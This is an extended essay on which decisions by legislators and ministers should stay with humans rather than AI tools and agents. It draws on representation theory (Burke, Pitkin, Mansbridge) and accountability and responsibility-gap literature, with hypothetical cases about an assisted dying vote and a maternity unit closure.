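# Which decisions in public office should remain with humans rather than AI

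## What officeholders decide, and where AI enters their work

An officeholder is someone, such as a legislator, minister, mayor or local councillor, who exercises public power under a mandate. The mandate is the authority to decide for other people, which one particular person receives through an election or a lawful appointment. That person's staff have no mandate of their own.

Staff do a great deal of legislators' work. Petersen (2022), in *Roles and Duties of a Member of Congress*, found very little that US legislators must do in person. House and Senate rules require members to be present and to vote, but no official job description exists beyond that. Members carry out some duties themselves and delegate the rest to staff. British MPs have no formal job description either, according to the House of Commons Library's *A guide to casework*. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional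 Staff* (2025), an analysis of 1,377 job advertisements, indicates how much members of Congress delegate. Legislative assistants draft bills and amendments, write floor statements and answer constituents' mail. Senate legislative directors oversee the recommendations on how their senator should vote. A British MP may have only four or five staff for all of this and for casework, which means helping individual constituents with, for example, benefits or visas.

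Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to instructions and now do some of this staff work. The Conservative MP Luke Evans gave the first AI-written speech in the UK Parliament in 2022, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*. Agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, without a person typing each request as they would to a chatbot. Wilson's example in *Keeping Pace*, a newsletter for congressional staff, is an agent that manages an inbox and sends replies with nobody at the keyboard. Wilson knew of no parliament that had formally approved agents for internal use by spring 2026, but the tools exist, so which parts of an officeholder's work a person must still do is now a practical question.

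### One bill, from the inbox to the vote

Suppose a legislature takes up a bill that would allow doctors to help terminally ill adults end their lives. Party leaders let their members vote as they wish, and one member has a few weeks to decide.

MPs' mail falls into two main categories, PoliticsHome reported: casework, and enquiries about policy or from campaigns. Some letters are both. A woman whose husband is dying may write about a bill before Parliament and then, four paragraphs later, about the hospice bed he cannot get. Many senders now use AI. Hollie Wickens, a caseworker for a Labour MP, told the Guardian that half of her office's emails involve it, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* describes 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible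 observers blamed AI for a surge in requests. Offices that receive these messages can also use a language model to translate a letter or find the writer's request in twenty pages. An agent can monitor the inbox and do this for every message as it arrives.

Then staff sort the mail. They log each message, group it with others on the same subject, match it to a standard reply if they have one, and tell the member what people are writing about. A language model can label messages in bulk. The British government has a tool for a similar job, reading responses to public consultations. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, by the government's own figures, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. The vendor of Frontbench, a product for MPs'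 offices, promises on PoliticsHome to automate more of the work by ranking emails by priority and separating out mass campaigns for bulk reply. An agent with access to the inbox could do the whole job, sending the standard letter, opening a case about the hospice bed, and showing the member the thirty messages it ranked highest. The US Senate forbids that kind of access under a rule, quoted in NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), that bars AI platforms from reaching email and shared files independently.

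The member also needs a briefing that condenses the bill, expert testimony and other countries' experience into a few pages. Aubrey Wilson told the Washington Examiner that congressional staff use language models for this much as they would use an intern, to summarise reports, turn a bill's text into talking points or pull the main points out of a witness's written statement. Some members use the models themselves. Senator Angus King got figures on wind and solar capacity from Claude before he questioned a cabinet secretary about cancelled energy projects. He told NOTUS that the tool was very useful for data but that "you have to be careful with it" for analysis. An AI agent needs less direction and can search dozens of sources on its own, then return a finished memo.

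The member eventually has to form a position. Petersen says most members do this by balancing or reconciling competing views "with their own judgment". A language model can set out the case on each side, estimate how her district would react and, if she asks, recommend a vote. An agent could prepare a recommendation for every item on the week's agenda without being asked. Senators already get advice on how to vote from their legislative directors. Evans was an early adopter of AI, but he told PoliticsHome that he would worry about anyone using it to "outsource either opinions or ideas to a computer".

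Say she decides to support the bill with one change. The bill covers patients whom doctors expect to die within six months, and she wants to extend that to twelve months for people with neurodegenerative diseases. A language model can draft the amendment and a speech in a minute or so, and it can make the speech sound like her. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (The Washington Post, 2026) reports that one aide was looking into giving a model his boss's past statements so that it could write in his boss's voice. An AI agent could also check the amendment against existing law, look for rival amendments, revise the text and, if it had access to the chamber's systems, file it.

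A chatbot can only advise a legislator on how to vote, but in a chamber that votes through software, an AI agent with her login could enter the vote for her. Legislatures have occasionally let other people cast a member's vote. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the US House let members name proxies to vote in their place.

Afterwards she explains herself to the people who wrote, to reporters, and perhaps to a hostile public meeting. A language model can draft a letter setting out her reasons and adjust it to each recipient, and an agent can send several hundred of these and answer follow-up questions. The Labour MP Mark Sewards tried a version of this in 2025 with a chatbot that answered constituents as an AI Mark Sewards. He had to add safeguards after PoliticsHome got it to give some odd replies. In The House's *We work for the AI minister*, Luna Mustfa, who advises the British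 AI minister, rules out using AI for personal letters because the sender "wrote to their MP expecting their MP". Civil servants, however, have long drafted ministers' replies for them to sign. Watts (2026), in *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose*, counted 181,927 incoming letters from MPs and peers in 2025.

### Assistance and delegation

In assistance, AI informs or drafts and a person decides. In delegation, the AI's output is the decision.

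Whether an officeholder has delegated a decision or only had help with it depends on whether she makes up her own mind, not on the kind of software she uses. A member who asks a chatbot how to vote and follows its answer without further thought has delegated her vote, even though the tool is simple and she pressed the button herself. An agent that works through fifty amendments overnight and gives her a table of their effects has only assisted her, provided she then makes up her own mind about them. Agents make delegation easier, though, because they can act on a result before anyone has looked at it.

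Administrative help is work that prepares or carries out a decision without making it, such as numbering amendments or posting a reply that the member has approved. A reserved decision is one that a person must make rather than delegate, though tools may help to prepare it or carry it out.

Requiring "a person" to decide doesn't specify which person. Williamson, in *AI in parliaments*, writes that decision-making power must remain with "MPs and their staff". Roberta Metsola, the President of the European Parliament, says elected representatives themselves must stay responsible for all legislative decisions, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*. A caseworker who picks the letters her MP will read satisfies Williamson's wording, but satisfies Metsola's only if picking letters is not part of a legislative decision.

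### How people pick out reserved decisions

When people say that some decision belongs with a human officeholder, they usually point to one of three marks.

One part of an officeholder's work is judgment, which means choosing between courses of action when facts and rules do not settle the choice. For example, a town council may have enough money to repair a bridge or a school roof, but not both. Even if the engineers agree on the condition of each and the law permits either repair, someone still has to decide which to fund.

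Another is personal conviction, a view the officeholder actually holds and for which voters may choose or reject her. The vote on assisted dying is a clear case. A candidate who believes it is always wrong to help someone die can tell voters so, and some will vote for her because of it and others against her. Speeches also matter, and *Roboter-Republik*, a German commentary from July 2026, treats them as the place where the public learns a representative's opinions and values.

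The third is public defence, which means giving one's reasons in public, taking questions on them and bearing the consequences. For example, a mayor who orders an evacuation before a flood that never comes may have to explain the order at a public meeting to residents who lost a day's wages and can vote her out. This duty is called answerability. It requires a named person to explain a decision to those entitled to question and sanction that person.

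The vote on assisted dying involves conviction, judgment and public defence, which is partly why hardly anyone would think of leaving it to a machine. Other decisions involve only some of these. A legislator who follows her party's instruction on a technical pensions bill may have no opinion about the bill and weigh nothing except the instruction, so her vote involves no conviction and almost no judgment. Her name is still in the voting record, and a pensioner at a public meeting can ask her why she voted that way. If the test is conviction, there is little reason to reserve her vote for a human, but there is more if the test is public defence, because she has to answer for the decision whoever worked it out.

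### Help that settles part of the decision

Sorting, summarising and drafting in the member's office look like administrative help, but each can settle part of the decision. The steps before the position and the vote therefore can't all be treated as administrative, with only those two reserved for the member.

How an office sorts its email affects whom the member hears. Georgina Kester-Harrison once sat up at three in the morning deleting abusive emails so that her boss, a government chief whip, would not find them when he logged in. In *What I learned about my 3,500 MPs' staff colleagues*, she describes this as a small kindness, which it was, but it also changed what he saw of the reaction to a controversial decision, at least for a few hours. Media Drum World reports that another MP's office has stopped answering automated email campaigns to make time for individual cases. mySociety's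 *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) warns that "unconsidered rationing" may follow as AI makes writing to officials easier. Staff in the two offices knew what they were leaving out, but if a model ranks the inbox, a letter about a hospice bed may end up at number 340 without anyone in the office having chosen to put it there.

The risk with summaries is mostly in what they leave out. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* points out that a chatbot's answer to an official includes some things, omits others and presents certain views as the consensus, all depending on the model's training and the phrasing of the question. Omissions are harder to catch than outright errors, though errors can also take work to expose. TechCentral.ie reports that experts needed two days to demonstrate that an AI tool had given a member of the European Parliament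 wrong legal advice. If the briefing on assisted dying mentions that doctors broadly support the bill but skips the objections of those who specialise in end-of-life care, every sentence in it may be true, and the member will not know that there were objections to consider.

AI comes closest to making the decision itself when it drafts laws, because legislators decide what a law does by choosing its wording. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* gives an example from a person who works with that office: a bill that defines "state" as the fifty states can exclude Washington DC and the tribal nations from a federal programme. A drafter who accepts the usual definition from a model may never notice that they have made that choice. The same is true of the choice between six months and twelve in the assisted dying bill. But a draft can also help people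 work out their own position. Mustfa finds that the most useful thing AI provides is "something to disagree with", and that the office arrives at the argument it wants by attacking the AI's version. Experiments are needed to show how often busy people challenge a draft and how often they let it through.

Human aides shape decisions in all these ways too, so AI's influence on a decision does not by itself mean that the officeholder has stopped making it. Evidence on the line between influencing a decision and making it comes from the law, experiments with people who approve AI output, and surveys of what the public will accept. Measurements of use, reported cases and the written rules of legislatures also show what officeholders do with these tools in practice and what their institutions allow.

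## The argument from representation: voters chose a person's judgment and convictions

When the member with the assisted dying bill stood for election, nobody could have listed for her constituents every question she would face over the next few years. They knew her party's programme and some of her opinions. For the rest, they had to go by what sort of person she seemed to be. One argument for keeping her decisions in human hands starts there:

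1. Voters choose a representative partly for how that person will judge matters that nobody foresaw.
2. That choice has a point only if the person's judgment then operates.
3. If she lets something else do the judging, her own judgment does not operate.
4. So by handing over the judgment she breaks the terms on which voters chose her.

The argument does not rule out using AI for administrative work such as numbering amendments, because voters don't choose candidates for how they would do it. It applies most directly to elected officials, though a prime minister who appoints someone usually cares about that person's judgment too.

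### The judgment Burke owed Bristol

The best-known version of this argument is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774, the day the city elected him to the House of Commons. Bristol's other member had just said that voters should be able to bind their representatives with instructions. Burke told the voters that he should give their wishes great weight and would always put their interests before his own. But he would not follow their instructions against his own opinion: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

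Burke's reason was that lawmaking depends on discussion, so the decision should come after it. Instructions from voters in Bristol would settle a vote before the debate began, and those voters might be three hundred miles from the people who heard the arguments. The same objection applies to a member who votes on Thursday as her AI agent recommended on Monday, without listening to anything in between. It would not apply if the model took in the whole debate before answering. Yet Burke also said that a representative must not sacrifice his judgment to "any man, or to any set of men living", and he would very probably have objected to a representative who let software replace his own judgment.

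Burke called his judgment a trust from Providence, not something he got from the voters or even the constitution. The numbered argument rests instead on what voters chose, so it can persuade people who do not share his religion. But this also makes the duty depend on what voters actually wanted when they chose.

*The Concept of Representation* (Pitkin, 1967), the usual starting point for modern work on the subject, reveals a weak point in Burke's own view. On Pitkin's reading, Burke believed that Parliament represents a few broad, fixed interests, such as trade and agriculture, which exist apart from what any individual wants. Birmingham elected nobody, but Bristol's members could represent it because both cities shared the trading interest. Members of Parliament were an elite whose job was to discover what was best for the nation. If that were their whole job, a machine that did it better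 would have a good claim to replace them.

Most political choices, though, involve no single interest to discover. If a town council can afford either a bridge or a school roof, drivers and parents will want different things, and some of them will change their minds during the meeting. Whoever decides has to put one group's claim ahead of the other's, and voters can reasonably care who does that even when all the facts are known.

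By 1780 Burke had gone against the wishes of Bristol's voters on several issues and could not have won again, according to an editor's note to the speech, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. The voters could reject him because they had learned how he judged from six years of his conduct. If his votes had come from an adviser he might replace at any time, the voters would have learned much less about how he would vote in the next six years. The same is true of a member who votes as a language model recommends, particularly because the developer may replace the model between elections.

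### Carrying out voters' wishes

Political theorists call Burke's position the trustee view. On the rival delegate view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* associates most strongly with James Madison, representatives should carry out their constituents' expressed wishes. (A delegate in this sense takes orders from voters. Delegation to AI is a different thing, though the delegate view may make it easier to defend.)

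If the member's job is to find out what her district wants and vote for it, her own judgment matters much less. A language model could read every letter and survey response, which she can't, and count the opinions more accurately than her staff do. It is not obvious why a person would be needed to turn that count into a vote. Some people would go further and give citizens AI agents to represent them directly.

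The delegate view still limits how officials may use AI. In *Representative Democracy Requires the Responsible Use of AI*, Pelissero, director of government ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, writes that members of the US House in particular should act as delegates. He welcomes AI that surveys constituents or summarises their messages. But he criticises a New York state assemblyman who in 2023 asked an AI tool what he should legislate on, got an answer about a gap in housing law, and introduced a bill that the AI had written. Pelissero objects that the assemblyman took his direction from a technology rather than from constituents. The gap may still have been worth closing, since Pelissero says only that it was unclear whether the bill was necessary or mattered to the people of the district. He accepts AI that reports voters' wishes or helps to carry them out, but not AI that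 supplies those wishes.

Constituents often have no wishes for a representative to report. Pitkin, quoted in Mises Wire, writes that a representative acts for people "most of whom seem incapable of forming an explicit will on political questions". That is harsh, but few constituents will have a settled view on whether a patient with a neurodegenerative disease should qualify at twelve months rather than six. A model meant to carry out their wishes on this would have to estimate what they would want if they thought about it, and that requires judgment.

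Simulating the constituents would not be enough either. Pitkin imagines standing in for a man called Jones at a financial conference because Jones is bad with figures. His representative has to ask what Jones wants or what would be good for him, and the two can differ. Asking what Jones would do is no help, because he would give up in horror at the figures and probably choose wrongly.

*Modes of Political Representation* (Andeweg and Thomassen, 2005) draws on interviews with Dutch MPs going back three decades. The Netherlands has no electoral districts, so the interviewers asked whether MPs should vote according to their own views or those of their party's voters. Some MPs disliked being made to choose, and one called it "a silly question". The share who chose their own judgment fell from 71% in 1972 to 40% in 2001. In 2001, another 40% said that it depended, and 21% would follow the party's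 voters.

Dutch voters were further from Burke's view of representation than their MPs were. In surveys from 2002 and 2003, between 76% and 85% of voters who gave an answer thought it more important for politicians to translate citizens' views into policy accurately than to seek support for their own party's views. Only 33% of MPs agreed. This counts against the claim that voters choose a person for her judgment. But the surveys are more than twenty years old and come from a country where nobody has a local member. The question also assumed that citizens had views to translate. Andeweg and Thomassen themselves point out that voters can settle policy in advance only if their preferences are stable and the political agenda is predictable, and the argument from representation concerns cases where the agenda was not predictable.

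Pitkin thought that each side in the old dispute was partly right. A representative must act herself, yet the voters must in some sense be acting through her. She need not follow their wishes on every vote, but she can't be persistently at odds with them. If Pitkin is right, a machine that only adds up opinions does too little to count as a representative. A machine that follows its own view of the public good, regardless of what anyone in the district wants, also fails, because the voters aren't acting through it. Human representatives can fail in the same ways, and a model that weighed wishes against interests might avoid both failures. To rule out that model too, one has to show that voters chose somebody else to do the weighing.

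### Choosing someone who already agrees with you

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's account of what voters do when they choose a representative. One way voters can control a representative is by sanctions. They assume that the representative's interests conflict with theirs, watch her closely, and vote her out if she misbehaves. Someone who sees elections this way might not mind whether the representative or an AI model worked out how she should vote, as long as there is a person to punish for the result.

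The other way is selection. Voters look for a candidate who already wants what they want, for reasons of her own, so they don't have to watch her as closely. Mansbridge calls such representatives gyroscopic because they look within themselves for how to act. Selection works only if the representative keeps acting on the motives she was chosen for after the election. If she lets a model decide, she no longer does, and her voters may be slow to notice because they trusted her.

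Mansbridge also describes representatives who mainly keep their campaign promises and others who try to anticipate what voters will reward at the next election. AI could do much of this work, since checking a bill against a manifesto is mostly careful reading and guessing how voters will feel in two years is forecasting. Real politics mixes all of these kinds of representation, and Mansbridge suggests thinking of selection as the core, with sanctions at the edges. If that is right, the claim that voters choose a person for their judgment is true of much, but not all, of what representatives do.

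### Free votes and personal conviction

The argument about judgment would be weaker if a model weighed hard cases more wisely than the member does, because her constituents might then prefer its judgment to hers. Personal conviction is different, because a conviction has to belong to somebody. A model or an aide can argue for her opposition to assisted dying, but can't hold that conviction for her.

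In free votes, parties give their members no instruction, so members can follow their own convictions. On 11 September 2026 the House of Commons rejected a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales end their lives, by 286 votes to 270. An almost identical bill had passed the year before with a majority of 23, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). The government was neutral, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not vote, because he did not want to "unduly influence the debate".

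Members on both sides drew on their own lives. LBC's *'She died alone with photos of us around her'* reports that Claire Hazelgrove, who supported the bill, told the Commons how her mother had ended her life alone after months of pain, unable to tell her family what she planned because of the law. Ashley Dalton, who has incurable breast cancer, spoke against the bill. Both knew terminal illness at first hand and came to opposite conclusions, but each could explain how her experience had led to her view. Dalton was arguably also speaking for patients outside her constituency, which Mansbridge would call surrogate representation.

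The bill's sponsor, Lauren Edwards, had set out her reasons in LabourList's *On assisted dying we must now have the courage of our convictions* (2026). She had come second in the ballot for backbenchers' bills and could have picked an easier subject. She comes from Victoria, the first Australian state to legalise assisted dying, and wrote that she had seen a society handle the question with compassion. She also appealed to public support, as a delegate would, so even on a matter of conscience members don't rely on conviction alone.

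A conviction can change and still be the member's own. Janet Daby changed her vote and explained that her "conscience was not at peace", according to *MPs vote against assisted suicide in 'victory for hope, compassion and life'* in Christian Today, which opposed the bill. An AI agent that had learned to vote as she had before would have got this vote wrong, because it would have followed a record she no longer agreed with.

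### Convictions formed with a language model

If the member has no firm view on assisted dying, spends an evening discussing it with a language model, and comes away a supporter, is the view hers?

An argument from an AI model can't be disqualified just because it came from outside. People get their convictions from parents, churches, books and friends, and nobody thinks that a member who changed her mind after talking to a hospice nurse is voting with the nurse's conscience. What she does with the argument afterwards seems to matter more. If she reads in a model's answer that doctors are bad at predicting how long a patient will live, she could take this to someone who knows, such as Zubir Ahmed, the cancer surgeon and MP who, according to the Los Angeles Times, told the Commons that his own six-month forecasts are wrong as often as they are right. She could then ask herself whether the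 point bothers her enough to outweigh the other considerations. By then, the model has shaped her view about as much as a good book would.

A member who asks the model for a position and a list of reasons, and memorises both, has only borrowed a conclusion, even if she sincerely believes what she says. She can be told apart from a member who holds the conviction by how she handles a new case. If a colleague proposes extending the bill to people with dementia, she has to ask the model again, while a member who holds the conviction can begin to work out what it implies, though she may find the question hard.

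That test is not perfect. Plenty of people can't extend their moral views to new cases, even when they formed those views without a machine. The test also misses a problem that appears only across the whole chamber. Each member might talk honestly with the same model and reach a view that is really her own, while small patterns in how the model presents the question push all the members slightly the same way. The September vote would have gone the other way if nine opponents of the bill had supported it. Burke wanted Parliament to reach the general good through "the general reason of the whole", which presumably needs members who reason differently from one another. Voters in several hundred constituencies chose different people, and they would lose some of what they chose even though no member had done anything wrong.

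### Members who follow the whip

Outside free votes, most members follow the whip, their party's instruction on how to vote. If a member can follow the whip on a pensions bill without breaking the terms on which voters chose her, it is hard to see why she could not follow an AI model's instruction.

The usual answer is that voters chose the party too. Its name was on the ballot, its programme was public, and many people who voted for the representative knew nothing about her except her party. Andeweg and Thomassen treat the loyal party member as a kind of delegate who takes instructions from the party rather than from the people. In following her party, she is still keeping to the terms on which she was elected. But an AI model did not stand for election, and voters had no chance to look at its programme.

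This answer works, but it limits the argument from representation. If a member always obeys the whip, software that voted the party line for her would change almost nothing that voters chose, so the argument gives only weak support to reserving such votes for a person. It does support preserving her freedom to rebel, which she can use only if she is paying attention when a vote comes up that she ought to rebel on.

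The argument from representation depends on voters' choice, so it can't be used to overrule them if they knowingly elect a candidate who promised to vote however a particular AI model recommended. She would be keeping her promise by following the model, and her voters could not complain that she had withheld her own judgment. They might have other complaints, for instance if the developer replaced the model a month after the election. Some constitutions also protect representatives from binding instructions, and people would still want someone to answer for the votes, but those are separate arguments.

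Without that kind of announcement, voters may never learn that a representative has handed a decision to an AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Suzanne Dovi uses "stoppage" to mean a representative's failure to use her authority to settle an outcome. Burnham's abstention was a public stoppage, and he gave a reason for it. A member who votes however a chatbot recommends has also failed to use her authority, but the record shows only an ordinary vote.

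### Speechwriters, lobbyists and think tanks

Politicians have long had speechwriters write their speeches and advisers suggest their positions. If this is compatible with representation, using an AI draft should be too.

That seems right for words. If a member tells her speechwriter what she thinks, reads the draft, cuts the paragraph she doesn't believe and delivers the rest, she has made the speech hers. She can do the same with a model's draft. Only the member herself could write some speeches from scratch, Hazelgrove's among them, but a drafter could still help with the order and phrasing.

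Advisers who supply the member's position are a harder case. She chose them, usually because they share her politics, and over the years she learns when to discount their advice. She can also learn a model's habits, but it doesn't share her politics, so she can't have chosen it for that reason. The difference is one of degree, since a weak minister with a forceful adviser may do less of her own judging than a confident minister with a chatbot.

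Lobbyists already write legislation for elected members, as critics fear AI will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions lobbyists who wrote legislation "word for word", including a bill to roll back the US financial reforms of 2010. One could reply that a member who gets a draft from a bank knows which way it will lean, while a model's leanings are harder to spot. But a defender of AI can say that the model has no client, and that a member with few staff might be better off with its draft than with the bank's.

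It is more consistent to hold a member who introduces a bank's bill and one who introduces a model's bill to the same standard. If she introduces it without thinking about it, she has broken the terms on which voters chose her. If she studies the draft, decides that it is good policy and would have dropped it otherwise, the position is hers wherever the text came from. The encyclopedia entry describes how the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld separates whose good a lawmaker aims at, and how much she fears losing her seat, from whether she relies on her own judgment or a third party's. A member can be public-spirited and afraid of losing the next election and still take her judgment from a bank, a think tank, a party leader or a language model.

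### Who adopts the position

After these objections, the argument supports only a weaker claim, that the representative must adopt the position herself unless the voters agreed to some other arrangement. To adopt a position, she has to understand what it commits her to and accept it for reasons she would stand by, while she can still reject it. The argument no longer supports any rule about who drafts a text, so speechwriters, lobbyists and models can all write the first version, and often the final one.

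So a model may write the clause and the speech for the assisted dying amendment, and may even be the first to suggest twelve months instead of six. She has adopted the amendment if she knows which patients it would bring in, thinks they should have the choice, and would have left it out if she had thought otherwise. Accepting twelve months only because it was in the draft is not enough.

This standard is hard to check because adoption happens in the member's head. She would file the same amendment and cast the same vote whether she had thought about the clause or accepted it without thinking. A log of who typed what would not reliably show which she had done, since someone can accept a draft unchanged after an hour's hard thought. It is easier to tell when a doctor at a public meeting asks her why a patient with motor neurone disease should qualify six months earlier than a patient with cancer,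 and she has to answer without looking it up.

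## The argument from public defence: someone must be able to answer

Another argument for keeping decisions with people does not depend on what voters had in mind when they chose the member. Anyone who uses public power over others owes them a public defence of its use. The doctor at the public meeting therefore has a right to an answer even if he voted for somebody else. Only a person can give that defence, so a person should make the decision.

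This argument covers appointed ministers and members who follow the whip, for whom the argument from representation was weak. But its last step needs more support, because a person can answer for a decision she did not make, as ministers do every day.

### What it takes to be held to account

The usual definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it.

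Suppose a health minister has to close either a coastal or an inland maternity unit because there aren't enough midwives for both. An AI system recommends closing the coastal unit, she approves, and a parliamentary committee asks why. The candidates for the role of actor, the one who must answer to the committee, are the AI system, the company that made it, the civil servant who ran it and the minister.

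In politics, actor and forum are usually linked by a chain of delegation. Voters hand power to representatives, who hand much of it to ministers, who hand much of it to civil servants, and each is accountable to those who delegated the power. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applied Bovens's definition to public bodies that use algorithms and counted only people as actors, partly because Busuioc saw little progress towards human-level AI. That reason is weaker now. A better one is that even a very capable system holds no office, so it has no authority that voters or Parliament could take back.

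The duty to explain also rules out the company, at least for this purpose. The company owes the ministry whatever the contract specifies, and it may have to answer to a court, but it doesn't have to explain to the coastal town why the unit should close. It may also treat the system's workings as a trade secret. Busuioc's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Its maker did not disclose the method, and journalists at ProPublica found signs of racial bias only by comparing the tool's scores with what defendants later did. The civil servant does have a duty to explain, but to the minister, who in turn must answer to Parliament. According to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* (2012), resolutions that both Houses passed in 1997 turned the minister's duty from a custom into a parliamentary rule.

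An AI system does best at taking questions. It could answer every resident of the coastal town at once, all night, and remain polite. It is less clear that its answers would be justifications. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener distinguishes an eyewitness, who reports what happened, from a person who answers for her conduct by giving her own reasons and the good she saw in acting as she did. A list of the factors that raised the coastal unit's score is closer to an eyewitness report. The company's engineers can explain how they built the system, but they never considered this town. The civil servant can probably explain the comparison better than the minister can.

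That leaves judgment and consequences. The committee can condemn a piece of software, and the ministry can retrain it or switch it off. Bovens would call this control, a wider idea than accountability, because retraining changes what the system does next without making it answer for what it did. He also says an actor must face possible consequences, though these can be as informal as having to explain herself in front of television cameras. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, add that penalties only work on someone who minds them, as people mind losing rank, income or years of their lives. If developers built a system that minded penalties, this part of the argument would weaken, though they would have created other problems. The company can lose a contract and the civil servant can lose her job, but voters cannot remove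 either of them.

Only the minister, then, both has a duty to answer to Parliament and can lose her office. But if the system chose the coastal unit and she approved the choice without examining it, she may have no reasons to give.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have mostly treated this as a problem of blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the ordinary view that whoever makes or operates a machine is responsible for what it does. That is fair if they can predict its behaviour. But nobody can fully predict a machine that learns from experience, so Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms.

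Some critics deny that there is a gap. Tigard presents a dilemma in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), which Danaher summarises in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, it was a mistake to demand someone to blame. This may be right about accidents, but it is less convincing about a maternity unit, because the residents are asking for an explanation from a government that claims authority over them, and they would have a right to one even if nobody had done anything blameworthy.

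Kiener thinks there is too much responsibility rather than too little. His main example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account because he caused a harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. By the same test, the engineers, testers, regulators and users of an AI system can all owe an account of the same harm, however small their contributions. The difficulty is then practical, because getting an explanation from many people who each owe one can be as hard as getting one when nobody does.

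Others accept that the gap exists but worry about it less. Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took proper care, and that society tolerates this if the risks are low enough and fairly shared. Danaher goes further, though he claims only that some gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will do something terrible whichever she chooses, and a machine that chose for her would lift some of that burden. The minister's choice between two towns is a milder case of the same kind. Delegating it might spare the minister some distress, but it would leave the coastal town with no one to ask.

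This debate only partly fits public office, because Matthias was writing about culpability, or who deserves blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes this from a gap in public accountability, which opens when citizens can't get an explanation of a public agency's decision. One cause is that some systems are hard for anyone to understand. Another is that discretion moves from the official who meets the citizen to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms. The paper cites Virginia Eubanks's account of American states that used contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, in which the contractors could not or would not explain the software's mistakes.

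Parliament will expect a minister to answer for a decision even if she could not have predicted the system's output. But she may not have a true explanation of why the coastal unit closed.

### Being liable, having reasons ready and having decided for them

When people say that a minister "takes responsibility" for a decision, they can mean several things. She may be formally liable for it, so she has to appear before a committee and might have to resign. She may be able to give good reasons for it. Or she may have made the decision for those reasons, and would have decided differently without them.

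People are often liable for a decision, or able to give good reasons for it, without having made it. A minister who apologises for a junior official's blunder is liable for something she never decided, and a barrister can give excellent reasons for a decision he had no part in. AI makes it much easier for an official to be liable for a decision and defend it articulately without having made it.

Suppose a system's recommendation to close the coastal unit reaches the minister with two hundred other pages, and she approves it after reading the first line. Before the hearing, she asks a language model for the best case for the closure. It answers that the inland unit has newer operating theatres, more midwives live near it, and an ambulance from the coast can get there in 35 minutes. She uses these reasons to answer questions for an hour without difficulty, and the chair thanks her for her candour.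 But the system that recommended the closure would have done so even if the ambulance took twice as long, because its ranking depended mostly on the likely sale price of the coastal site.

She has wronged the committee, because she let it believe that it was testing the grounds of her decision. If a member shows that summer traffic doubles the ambulance's journey, she only has to find another argument, whereas a minister who had relied on the 35 minutes would have to reconsider the decision. She has also wronged the people of the coastal town, probably more seriously. They might have had a good case against closing a maternity unit for the value of its land, but they never got to make it because nobody told them that the land mattered.

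People often give reasons after the fact, and good reasons may well justify closing the unit no matter who thought of them or when. But the committee is also asking about the minister's conduct, and good reasons she found on Thursday do not show that she acted well on Tuesday.

She could still put most of this right before the hearing by ringing the ambulance service and looking at the staffing figures, provided she is prepared to reverse the closure. If she then keeps it, she will have decided for those reasons, though later than she should have, and she would only have to be honest about when she did so.

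She could also truthfully tell the committee that she followed the system because its earlier recommendations had turned out well. That is a real reason, and the committee can test it by checking those recommendations. It might be a complete defence for relying on a flood forecast, but it is a poor one for the decision about the maternity unit, because a good record of predicting costs or staffing can't show that the price of a site should matter more than a longer journey for women in labour.

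### Citizens who can't follow the process

The coastal town might have a complaint even if the minister had been honest throughout. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), gives the name "algocracy" to government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. He is less concerned with secrecy than with processes that people could not follow even if they saw everything. His argument is short:

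1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each new item to any shelf with space. This saves space and speeds up orders, but books may end up beside kitchen appliances, and workers can't find anything without the software's directions. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it arranges the items.

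Most people could not explain how their pension is calculated, but Danaher argues that they need to know more than a system's purpose when the state uses force. If software picks people for tax audits, telling them that it finds likely evaders is not enough. To treat them as equals, the state must let them examine and challenge the factors that count against them, though they don't need every technical detail. By this standard, the coastal town needs to know that the value of the site weighed heavily, but not how the software stored the number.

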